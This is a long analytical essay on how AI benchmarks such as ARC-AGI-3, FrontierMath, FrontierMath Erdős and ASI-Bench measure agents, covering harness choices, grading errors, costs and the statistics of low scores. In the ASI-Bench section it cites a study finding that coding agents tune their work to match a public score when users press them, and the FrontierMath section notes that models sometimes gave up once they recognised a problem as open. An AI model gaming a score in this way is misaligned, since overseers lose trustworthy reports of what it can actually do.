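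Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the foundation's objection to hand-made harnesses doesn't apply to them. Chollet accepted this in a reply quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general settings that are available to every customer. He acknowledged that running each company's model with different settings could be unequal, but found this acceptable as long as testers report the settings and the cost.

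That headline's claim is doubtful because Sol's 38.3% comes from the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% from the semi-private ones. ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which set is harder. Its April paper describes the hidden games as significantly more difficult, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder. Sol's results in the official harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper's account better.

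When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, the foundation tested it on the semi-private games with both harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface, and the model has to write down anything it will need later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own memory features, which for Astra are retained reasoning and compaction. The table gives the score and cost at each reasoning effort setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

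| Reasoning effort | Standard score (%) | Provider Adapter score (%) | Standard cost (thousand $) | Provider Adapter cost (thousand $) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26 | 17 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37 | 18 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 41 | 19 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48 | 19 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38 | 21 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 50 | 23 |

The foundation doesn't average its scores over several runs, so the differences among the Provider Adapter scores mean little, but the difference between the two harnesses is much too large to be chance. With reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored higher in the Provider Adapter harness than it did at maximum effort in the Standard one, and it cost less. The 99.9% run still cost about $340 per game, whereas the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

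OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, used the higher figure, 99.9%, and declared that the model had reached the benchmark's ceiling. Many people then compared that figure with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the two numbers come from different harnesses, and noted that TNW's own earlier coverage had made the same comparison. In the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

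ARC Prize now publishes both figures because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, and the foundation believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with this harness. The Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the memory features its maker designed for it.

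The Standard figure is better for ranking models, but the Provider Adapter figure seems fairer for comparing agents with people, because the human testers could also remember what they had been thinking a move earlier. Astra's missing 37 points in the Standard harness probably reflect poor note-taking more than an inability to learn the games, since it solved nearly all of them once the harness preserved its reasoning. Some of the earlier models' failures may have had the same cause, though Sol's 38.3% suggests that memory was only part of their problem.

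The foundation called Astra's result a major milestone but did not claim the model is artificial general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the foundation is considering how future benchmarks could test open-ended innovation.

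## Can a benchmark use problems that no human has solved?

People had already done the projects in *Agents' Last Exam* and won the games in ARC-AGI-3 before any agent tried them. In some parts of mathematics, a benchmark can use problems that no human has solved, because checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Epoch AI has built two benchmarks from such problems, and AI systems have produced solutions on both that mathematicians care about. Neither benchmark can give a stable score for long, because each solved problem drops out of use and nobody knows how hard the remaining ones are or whether they all have solutions.

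### The hardest problems with known answers

Epoch AI started with problems whose writers knew the answers. Its FrontierMath benchmark has several hundred unpublished problems in four tiers. Epoch describes Tiers 1 to 3 as ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. The model can run Python code and must submit a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number. The best models solved about 2% of the first problems when they came out in November 2024, according to Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills*.

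The best score on Tier 4 rose from about 5% at the tier's launch in July 2025 to 48% in May 2026. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated (*The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, 2026).

The September score comes from a corrected set of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) documents an update on 12 June that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The institute corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7, which left 43. Two of those are public and don't count towards the score, so a score of 97.6% must be 40 out of 41 problems.

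Because 19 of the original 50 problems needed repair or removal, the 48% score in May might have been closer to the highest attainable score than it looked. The testing conditions also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records a tenfold increase in the token limit in November 2025, because models kept reaching the old one. In January, Epoch repaired a faulty grader and gave five configurations of OpenAI models credit for a correct answer. At launch, connection errors affected 8 of Grok 4's 48 attempts, and Epoch generally counted such attempts as wrong. These changes probably explain only a small part of the rise from 5% to 97.6%, but they make the size of each increase uncertain.

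OpenAI, which developed Astra, paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to a subset of it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that access raised Astra's score. An open problem avoids this concern because it has no known answer for a funder to see.

### How Epoch chose its open problems

FrontierMath: Open Problems began in January 2026 with 14 problems and had 50 by the end of July. Mathematicians proposed questions from their own research. For the pilot, they estimated how many people had seriously attempted each one, with answers ranging from 2–4 to 50–100. They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would have to work full time to have an even chance of solving it. Those guesses ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years. Epoch AI reports that the mathematicians generally thought their guesses might be no better than noise.

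An editorial board of three mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik, reviewed the proposals. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four levels of significance:

- A "moderately interesting" problem is at least ten years old, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has links to broader questions.
- A "solid result" is of a standard that a strong researcher would be happy to reach with their typical work.
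- A "major advance" would catch the attention of the typical person in a broad area such as number theory.
- A "breakthrough" would interest the typical mathematician in any area and might be one of the best results of the year.

These levels describe how much a solution would matter, not how hard the problem is for an AI system, which nobody can know in advance.

Epoch tests new flagship models four times on each problem, with web search, programming tools and up to a million tokens of output. Once somebody solves a problem, a later model could look up the answer, so Epoch retires the problem and keeps a tally of what AI has solved at each level instead of publishing percentage scores.

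### A polynomial that nobody had found

One of the pilot problems, rated a major advance, is to find a polynomial with a particular symmetry. A polynomial of degree 23 has 23 roots, which are the values of x that make it zero. Some ways of rearranging the roots preserve every equation with rational coefficients that holds among them, and these rearrangements make up the polynomial's Galois group. For x² − 2, whose roots are √2 and −√2, the group has two rearrangements, leaving the roots alone and swapping them. For a typical polynomial of degree 23, all of the roughly 2.6 × 10²² possible rearrangements qualify. The problem is to find one for which only 10,200,960 qualify and these form the Mathieu group M23.

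M23 is one of the 26 exceptional groups called sporadic groups, and it was the last without a known polynomial of this kind. The full instruction in Epoch AI's *Inverse Galois* is only a few lines long. The coefficients must be whole numbers with fewer than 100 digits, and the answer must be in the notation of Magma, an algebra program. A computer can quickly check whether a given polynomial has the right Galois group, but no known search method could find one. As a warm-up, Epoch asked the same question about the related group M22, for which textbook answers exist. In the pilot, models generally solved such warm-ups, but on the real problems they sometimes gave up after identifying the question as open.

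*The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* (Huang, Jackson and colleagues, August 2026) gives a polynomial whose Galois group is M23. It begins x²³ − 184x²¹ − 1150x²⁰, and its largest coefficient has 14 digits. The researchers found it partly through numerical approximations with no control on the errors, so the intermediate steps did not prove the result. They then used Magma to confirm the Galois group exactly. The same check works however the polynomial is found, so a benchmark can pose the problem without knowing a solution.

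For the same reason, the check can't show who deserves the credit. Huang and colleagues had used Claude and ChatGPT models to search the literature, write code, rule out approaches and devise computational strategies. Epoch AI marked the problem as solved by humans because the team's comments didn't make it clear that AI had contributed the core ideas. One team member thought it practically impossible to draw a sharp line between the human and AI contributions. A day later, Epoch provisionally credited AI with solving another problem, which was to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a 668-by-668 grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. An Anthropic researcher had attributed the solution to three people and Claude. In September, Epoch added a "human + AI" label for solutions in which AI was instrumental but didn't work autonomously.

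### What this kind of check leaves out

The method works for questions whose answer is a concrete object or an algorithm. Most open problems instead require a proof of a general statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. A program could confirm a counterexample, but no number of successful tests would prove the hypothesis. Epoch left it out because mathematicians generally believed that no counterexample existed, in which case an AI system's failure to find one would mean nothing. The remaining problems tend to be in combinatorics and number theory, and solving them may rarely require a new theory. Epoch concedes that AI may be unusually well suited to them.

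Even among problems that fit, some are probably impossible. A program can confirm that an object has the right properties, but it can't confirm that no such object exists, and some objects may be too large to check. Epoch roughly estimates that at least 10% and, it hopes, less than 40% of the 50 problems (between 5 and 20) have no solution of the required form. In July it also removed two problems because their checking programs weren't reliable enough at recognising correct solutions. One was a question about knots, described in the pilot as a potential breakthrough.

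The first problem that AI solved is no longer on the list either. Will Brian and Paul Larson posed it in a 2019 paper but couldn't answer it, and Brian had rated it moderately interesting. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how two people got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, after which three other model configurations also solved it at least some of the time. In July Epoch decided that the problem had never been significant enough. This fits the levels it published that month, since a question from 2019 isn't ten years old. But Epoch had presented the benchmark as a way to record a problem's significance before anyone solved it, and it changed this problem's rating after the solution.

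### Formal proofs of Erdős problems

Epoch's other benchmark of open problems, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), accepts proofs. It contains 68 conjectures from the many hundreds of mathematical questions that Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed. Bloom runs a website that catalogues these questions, 652 of which were still open in August 2026, and he chose the ones he thought were the hardest and most interesting.

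The model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Mathlib, a shared library, supplies existing Lean definitions and theorems. Since a disproof counts as a solution, an agent can still complete a task whose conjecture is false. In principle, a conjecture could also be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms. A program called Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the given statement, without altered definitions or extra assumptions.

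Human error could then matter mainly in the translation of the conjecture into Lean. Fifty of the 68 statements come from *Formal Conjectures* (2026), an open library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI translated the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them.

Five models got one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, which gave it a score of 3%.

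### What a $300 limit hides

Astra solved a third conjecture in that run, Erdős problem 1, but the solution doesn't count because it cost $405. The problem dates from 1931 and is about sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set 1, 2, 4, 8 has this property, and so does 3, 5, 6, 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers is always at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ, and Astra disproved this.

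Astra exceeded the $300 limit only because OpenAI hadn't yet published its prices. Epoch's harness calculated its costs using the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half as high, and Adamczewski and Bloom corrected them afterwards. With the right prices, the harness would have stopped the attempt at the limit and recorded another failure, with no sign of how close Astra was to a solution.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists five conjectures that Astra solved at least once across all attempts:

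| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The official run solved the two conjectures that Astra solved in every attempt. For the others, both budget and luck mattered. But spending more didn't always help, as 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures solved none of them. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. Their combined result isn't a benchmark score because the budgets and the number of attempts varied.

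The $300 also has to pay for both finding an argument and writing it in Lean, including any established theorem that the argument needs and Mathlib lacks. In May an OpenAI model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. The written proof was 18 pages long, but a later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. An agent could therefore solve a conjecture within the budget but run out of money while formalising it.

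The cost per solved problem can look much lower when failed attempts are left out. In August OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra had solved ten open problems, and put the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000, or $200 per problem (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Epoch spent about $44,000 per solved conjecture, counting every failed attempt and several repeat solutions. OpenAI's figure appears to leave out the work of formalising the proofs and the problems on which the model failed. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, confirmed that there were such failures. The problems were also different, and OpenAI used Sol's lower prices.

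### Hard problems and neglected ones

A problem can stay open for fifty years because it is very hard or because hardly anyone has worked on it. Bloom criticised the use of his website as a benchmark for this reason. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques.

The count also depends on what someone includes. In an earlier experiment, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran a system that writes Lean proofs on all 353 Erdős statements then in Google DeepMind's library, and it resolved nine. Adamczewski and Bloom found that these nine belonged to seven problems, since some were parts or variants of a problem, and that only four of the seven problems were unambiguously resolved.

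For the new benchmark, Bloom chose only problems whose solution by a human would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Most have received much attention in recent decades, and he estimated that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre. He acknowledges that the selection still reflects one mathematician's taste. The problems also aren't entirely independent, since seven of the 68 conjectures concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which all sums of two members are different).

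An AI system's training data can't contain a complete solution to a problem that is really open, but it may contain most of one. For example, an existing theorem may nearly solve the problem without the mathematicians who tried it knowing about the theorem. A solution that relied on such a theorem would be better evidence of the system's wide reading than of its originality. The two are hard to separate, because human mathematicians also solve open problems by recombining known techniques. After a first look at Astra's repeated solutions, Adamczewski and Bloom could roughly count the distinct arguments, but they expect experts to need much longer to judge how new the ideas are.

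The First Proof project avoids some of these problems by using questions that mathematicians have solved but whose solutions they have not yet published. Each question therefore has a solution of known difficulty that can't be looked up. In the project's second round, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on 7 of the 10 questions. However, human referees have to read the proofs. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, and every new system's proofs would also need human review.

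### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reports that the model solved at least 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had posed. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* more cautiously reports solutions and progress on 372 problems. The caution is justified, since one of the most prominent results was a step towards the Riemann Hypothesis, not a proof. The success rate was therefore at most about 9%.

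Knowing the number of attempts is an improvement on the August announcement, but OpenAI hasn't published which problems the model failed to solve, so readers can't tell from the total whether the failures were mostly famous problems or included many easy ones.

The evidence that the results are correct is uneven. Only 127 of the solved problems come with Lean code. Three of the manuscripts without Lean proofs have since disappeared from the collection, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026). OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised treating such claims as unverified until other people can use the model and replicate the results.

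By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures in Epoch's benchmark, many of them in OpenAI's manuscripts, according to the results page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). That count includes solutions by anyone at any cost, so it isn't comparable with Astra's score of 3%. These solutions may be in future models' training data. Epoch's remedy is to leave out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. This is fair, but the remaining set will be smaller and probably harder, so new scores won't be comparable with the original ones.

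Some mathematicians object to using open problems to test AI models. In September OpenAI claimed that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize Problem about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million award. Soon afterwards, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in an open letter that using open problems to test new models could shut down lines of inquiry without producing new techniques, questions or understanding. More than 8,000 colleagues have signed the letter.

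### The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is that the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, all lie on a single line. If so, the primes are spread about as evenly as they could be. Alpöge published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code in 175,187 files, but no proof in ordinary mathematical writing.

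The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Mathlib Initiative and the organisation that develops Lean endorsed their joint statement, which Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes. Sutherland ran his own checks with several independently written proof checkers. He found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

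Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, but people have to confirm that the statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. The reviewers found that it matched the definition already in Mathlib. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described that formal statement the year before, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to suit their argument. This makes the result much better supported than the manuscripts that came without Lean code.

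The proof also covers a generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not every broader version. On 22 November the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium Prizes, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

The checks establish that the theorem is true, but not how much of the work Claude could have done alone. Alpöge steered the research for about six weeks and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me" near the end. He didn't state which version of Claude he had used, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The project had no fixed budget, and a failure rate can't be calculated from a single success. The result is much stronger evidence of what a mathematician and an AI system can achieve together than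 of how often an agent would solve such a problem by itself.

Alpöge has acknowledged he doesn't yet understand all the parts that Claude worked out. According to thezvi, Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines by 26 November, and mathematicians are trying to rewrite the argument so that people can follow it.

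## Can a benchmark measure how much guidance an agent needs?

When a person and an AI system solve a problem together, the solution doesn't show how far the system would have got with less help. ASI-Bench, which a group led from Tsinghua University published in August 2026, tests this by giving agents the same research projects with different amounts of guidance. It has 60 projects in 11 fields, from mathematics to robotics. The agents' average score falls by nearly half without the guidance. It is less clear which part of the guidance accounts for the drop. The projects also all lead to results that the benchmark's makers already have.

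### One project at four levels

Zhou and colleagues pose each project four times with the same data, required outputs and grading, changing only the prompt. The B1 prompt contains the full procedure, B2 only the method, and B3 only the goal and the data. B4 adds irrelevant information to the B3 prompt.

In one of the projects, the agent studies a pattern that changes over time on a flat surface. It gets a file of parameters, a series of snapshots and a starting state. It must work out how the pattern evolves, predict what it will look like at a later time, and submit the prediction with physical measurements, plots and its code.

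At B1 the prompt gives the equation behind the pattern, a variant of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. The prescribed solution treats the pattern as a sum of waves. A wave with wavenumbers kₓ and k_y (roughly, how tightly its ripples are packed in each direction) would by itself grow or shrink at the rate

L = −α + kₓ² + μk_y² − νkₓ⁴ − 2γkₓ²k_y² − δk_y⁴.

A further term, which the prompt also gives in full, transfers energy between waves.

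The fourth powers make this hard to compute. If α is 0, ν is 1 and the waves vary only in the x direction, then L = k² − k⁴. A wave with k = 0.5 grows at a rate of about 0.19, so it takes several units of time to change much. A wave with k = 10 shrinks at a rate of 9,900, and the simplest numerical method is unstable unless each time step is shorter than about 0.0002. Mathematicians call such equations stiff. The B1 prompt specifies an algorithm for this problem, ETDRK4, which handles the L part exactly. It also gives the formulas line by line, so the agent mainly has to turn them into working code.

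The B2 prompt leaves out the equation itself but describes it as nonlinear with fourth-order terms. It also lists the effects involved, such as weak damping, and recommends a wave-based method that can handle stiffness, with ETDRK4 as one of several reasonable options. The parameter file lists the coefficients under neutral names.

At B3 the agent learns only that the data come from a nonlinear system with complex patterns, and it has to identify or construct an equation itself. B4 adds descriptions of other equations that produce patterns, a list of numerical methods, notes with wrong guesses ("maybe it is phase-field or Cahn-Hilliard?") and chatter about sports and semiconductor markets.

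### The scores at each level

Zhou and colleagues tested 18 combinations of harness and model without external tools. They ran 17 of them three times and the one with Claude Opus 5 once. The table gives mean scores out of 100 for some of the combinations and for all 18 together. "Xhigh" and "ultra" are reasoning effort settings.

| Harness and model | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (ultra) | 71.78 | 49.57 | 51.60 | 50.41 |
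| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol (xhigh) | 62.75 | 42.96 | 40.86 | 40.74 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 72.29 | 45.80 | 40.70 | 42.39 |
| Claude Code, GLM-5.3 | 63.05 | 35.45 | 33.09 | 35.01 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57.57 | 35.28 | 29.29 | 30.46 |
| MiMo Code, MiMo V2.5 Pro | 27.73 | 11.33 | 11.50 | 14.11 |
| Mean of all 18 | 50.91 | 29.10 | 26.62 | 26.99 |

About 90% of the drop in score from B1 to B3 occurs between B1 and B2. Removing the procedure lowers the average score by 21.82 points, and removing the method as well lowers it by only another 2.48. The second drop is small but probably real, since 15 of the 18 combinations scored lower at B3 than at B2.

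The distractors made almost no difference. They are fairly mild, at least in the pattern project. The B4 prompt tells the agent to ignore irrelevant information, and its list of numerical methods includes both ingredients of the B1 solution, so the prompt may help the agent as well as distract it.

GPT-5.6 Sol at its ultra setting was the only system to score above 50 at B3. Raising its effort from xhigh to ultra added 10.74 points at B3 and 9.03 points at B1, where the prompt gives full instructions. The extra effort therefore seems to have made the model better at the projects in general, though Zhou and colleagues take the B3 gain as a sign that more reasoning improves scientific autonomy.

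These figures are from August and don't include GPT-6 Astra or anything newer. 机器之心's *AI能否独立开展科研？* (2026), a Chinese report on the benchmark, gives slightly different averages, 50.92 at B1 and 27.17 at B3, for a set of systems that includes the Apex Research harness. Apex Intelligence, which makes that harness, builds AI systems for scientific discovery and also hosts the benchmark. The paper's table leaves the harness out, but the company still has an interest in how people use and regard the benchmark.

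### Which part of the guidance do agents miss?

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete research procedure, rather than choosing the method. Token and time use give this some support. Agents used the most of both at B2, averaging 6.91 million tokens and 49.7 minutes per task, compared with 4.35 million tokens and 37.8 minutes at B1. At B3, they used only about 25% more tokens than at B1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that naming a method can commit an agent to a direction but leave it to reconstruct all the missing details.

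The two steps don't remove comparable amounts of help. In the pattern project, the step from B1 to B2 removes the equation along with the procedure. An agent could write an excellent solver at B2 and still fail because it applied the solver to the wrong equation. That would be a failure of scientific modelling rather than a failure to carry out a known method. The failure analysis that 机器之心 describes fits this explanation rather well. In that analysis, 62% of failures involved scientific decisions (modelling, choice of method and judgements about robustness), and about 26% were purely numerical.

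The small drop from B2 to B3 doesn't show that agents choose methods well, either. If an agent can't carry out the right method even when told which one to use, choosing the wrong one barely lowers its score. The choice of method could matter much more if agents get better at execution.

Some of the loss may also come from the grading. Each project has a script that generates a reference result, and the B1 prompt includes the parameter choices an agent needs to follow the makers' procedure. An agent that makes different but defensible choices at B2 might get a result that doesn't match the reference. Reviewers looked for mismatches between the goal and the grader, and the makers revised or dropped the tasks that had them. A human baseline would be a better check, but Zhou and colleagues don't report one. If experts with the B3 prompt also scored 50, we could learn little about AI from the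 missing points.

The focus on withdrawn guidance also distracts from a larger problem, which is that most of these agents had serious trouble carrying out detailed instructions. Even with the full procedure, the agents lost an average of 49 points out of 100, twice the additional loss when all guidance was removed. Scores near 100 should be attainable, because the benchmark's makers ran every reference solution through its grader.

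### Varying difficulty instead of labelling it

Whatever explains the drop, ASI-Bench's design has an advantage over a tier of hard tasks. The hardest tier of *Agents' Last Exam* contains different tasks from the easier ones, so a lower score there could be due to the subject, the length of the job, the grader or how the makers picked the tasks. ASI-Bench uses the same projects at every level, so a difference between levels must come from the prompt or from chance. Earlier benchmarks did a little of this. ScienceAgentBench, for example, compares agents with and without expert knowledge, but it has no steps in between.

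The comparison can separate systems that score about the same at one level. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at ultra are practically tied at B1, but Sol is 10.9 points ahead at B3. Opus 5 had only one run, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The number of points lost is a poor measure of dependence on guidance, though. MiMo V2.5 Pro in MiMo Code lost fewer points between B1 and B3 than Sol did at ultra (16.24 against 20.18) because it started with so few. MiMo kept 41% of its B1 score, while Sol kept 72%.

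The levels measure how much an agent benefits from guidance given at the start, whether or not it needs that guidance. *PersonaScienceBench* (2026) turns the same projects into a collaboration. The agent starts with the B3 prompt, and a simulated researcher who knows the B2 guidance can offer it as optional advice. The agent also has to submit its approach for approval. *PersonaScienceBench* warns that scores from this version don't measure autonomous performance. Still, a record of which advice an agent used would be closer to a measure of need than the levels are.

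### Why 51.60 doesn't mean half the projects

ASI-Bench scores include partial credit. A grader applies gates similar to those in *Agents' Last Exam*, then adds up weighted marks for different parts of the result. An average of 50 could come from an agent that completes 30 projects perfectly and scores zero on the other 30, or from one that earns half marks on all 60 and completes none. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many projects any system completed in full.

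On other benchmarks, the pass rate is often far lower than the average score. Arab 48's *رغم تقدمها* (2026) reports on a test of 273 software changes by researchers from Alibaba and several Asian universities. GPT-6 Astra met 69.9% of the requirements on average but completed only 26.4% of the tasks. The relative gap was wider in *EXP-Bench* (2025), which asks agents to carry out experiments from AI research papers. Agents scored 20–35% on individual aspects such as the design or the code, but produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time. Sol's pass rate at B3 could therefore be a small fraction of its average score of 51.60.

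Partial credit prevents a floor effect here. The B3 scores range from 11.50 to 51.60, so the benchmark can separate weak systems as well as strong ones, whereas a pass rate might have been close to zero for nearly all of them.

### Discovery or rediscovery?

In *ASI-Bench: At the Dawn of Artificial SuperIntelligence*, Zhou and colleagues describe the difference between B1 and B3 as a gap between execution and "autonomous discovery". Their test of innovation is whether an agent can choose a method independently.

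But the makers must know the result in advance to grade it. They began with more than 1,300 ideas from scientific sources, and their instructions to contributors require a deterministic and reproducible target result. In the pattern project, an agent succeeds by recovering an equation of a known type and solving it with known techniques. The prediction depends on the particular data, so the agent can't just recall it, but it may well have read about the equation and the algorithm in training. OpenAI acknowledged a similar limit in its MedChemBench, a set of 99 drug chemistry questions taken from papers and patents. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 推出 MedChemBench 基准，评估 AI 辅助药物研发能力*, the company couldn't rule out that models had already seen the published material.

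B3 is best described as a test of rediscovery without instructions. Such a test is still useful, since working scientists spend much of their time recognising which known model fits new data. It is also fairly short, as the agents took about 45 minutes per project. An agent that found something the makers had overlooked would get no credit unless the grader happened to allow for it, and might lose marks.

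Other evaluations come closer to discovery, but their grading is less reliable or more expensive. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) again needed about 30 referees to grade answers to ten mathematical problems. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which agents had six days and thousands of dollars to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors rejected both attempts. They found some of the proposed directions impressive, but the agents had soon abandoned these on the basis of poor or synthetic data. This is consistent with Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that agents find it easier to have an idea than to follow it through. However, the test covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the attempts.

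Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems 15 open problems from specialists at US national laboratories. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions, Inc. Russia reported in November. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also one of the systems tested, where it came first. Human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

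### A claimed score of 79.86 without a language model

On 4 November 2026 Unizen AI, a Swedish company, announced in a press release that its software had scored 79.86 on ASI-Bench, with almost identical scores at all four levels. The company claims 79.92 at B3, more than 28 points above Sol. The software ran on a laptop, at an estimated $0.20 for electricity and wear, and used no language model while solving the tasks. The company had built a separate mathematical model for each task in advance, and the $0.20 does not include that work.

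This is an unofficial claim by a vendor. Unizen AI ran the public grading software itself on the public version of the tasks, whose reference answers anyone can read. It declined to be scored on the organisers' private set because that would have meant handing over its software's outputs, which it considers intellectual property. The press release emphasises a chain of cryptographic hashes, which can show that nobody altered the records afterwards but not whether a model would work on data its developers hadn't seen.

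The software's scores are flat across levels because it never reads the prompts, so withdrawing guidance doesn't affect its B3 score. Its developers chose the methods beforehand and could consult the B1 procedures and the reference answers while doing so. The software probably doesn't just return those answers, since it would then likely score much closer to 100. But developers can adjust a model until it matches published answers. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents do something similar when a user keeps pressing them to raise a public score.

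If the claim is true, a set of programs that does no research during the test can outscore every agent in the paper on a benchmark of scientific autonomy. The public grader checks results but cannot detect who chose the method, or when. A B3 score is evidence of autonomy only if the system first encounters the project during the test. In practice, this requires private tasks and organisers who run the system themselves.

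## How much does a score near zero tell us?

An agent that scores 0% on a top tier may be nowhere near solving any of the tasks, or it may have failed several of them because of one mistake in each. On a long task, a single error can turn hours of correct work into a fail. A zero on a few dozen tasks only rules out a high pass rate, and it gives little idea of how soon the score will rise. Benchmark makers also often choose hard tasks by running current models on them.

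### What 38 failures rule out

Most of the systems in the paper on *Agents' Last Exam* passed none of the 38 tasks in its hardest tier. If an agent passes each task independently with probability p, it fails all 38 with probability (1 − p)³⁸. If p is 1%, this probability is 68%, so zero is the most likely score. If p is 5%, it is still 14%.

A 95% confidence interval contains the values of p that would not make the result too surprising. The two-sided version allows 2.5% at each end, so solving (1 − p)³⁸ = 0.025 gives an upper bound of about 9%. Someone who only wants an upper bound can put the whole 5% on that side, which lowers the bound to 7.6%. The rule of three approximates this one-sided bound as 3/n after n attempts without a success, which is about 8% for 38 attempts.

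An agent that passes one of the 38 tasks scores 2.6%, with a two-sided interval from 0.07% to 13.8%. This overlaps almost completely with the interval for zero passes, so the two scores can't be reliably distinguished. If one agent passes no tasks and another passes five, a sign test, which uses only the tasks where the two agents differ, gives a p-value of 0.06. With six passes, the p-value is 0.03. An agent therefore needs six passes, a lead of 16 percentage points, to be significantly better than one with none at the usual 5% level.

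The calculation treats the 38 tasks as independent random draws from a larger population of tasks. Nobody drew them that way, so 9% isn't a bound on how often the agent would pass hard professional tasks in general. But as long as the runs are independent, 9% is a bound on the agent's chance of passing on another try, averaged over these 38 tasks, even if that chance differs from task to task.

More runs help with the narrower question. If the agent tries each task five times and fails all 190 attempts, the bound on its average falls to 1.9%. But the extra runs add little information about other tasks, because there are still only 38 tasks in the sample. Similar tasks weaken the evidence further. If the 38 tasks amounted to only 20 distinct jobs, the bound for the wider population would be 17%, even if those jobs were a random sample.

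### Choosing tasks that models fail

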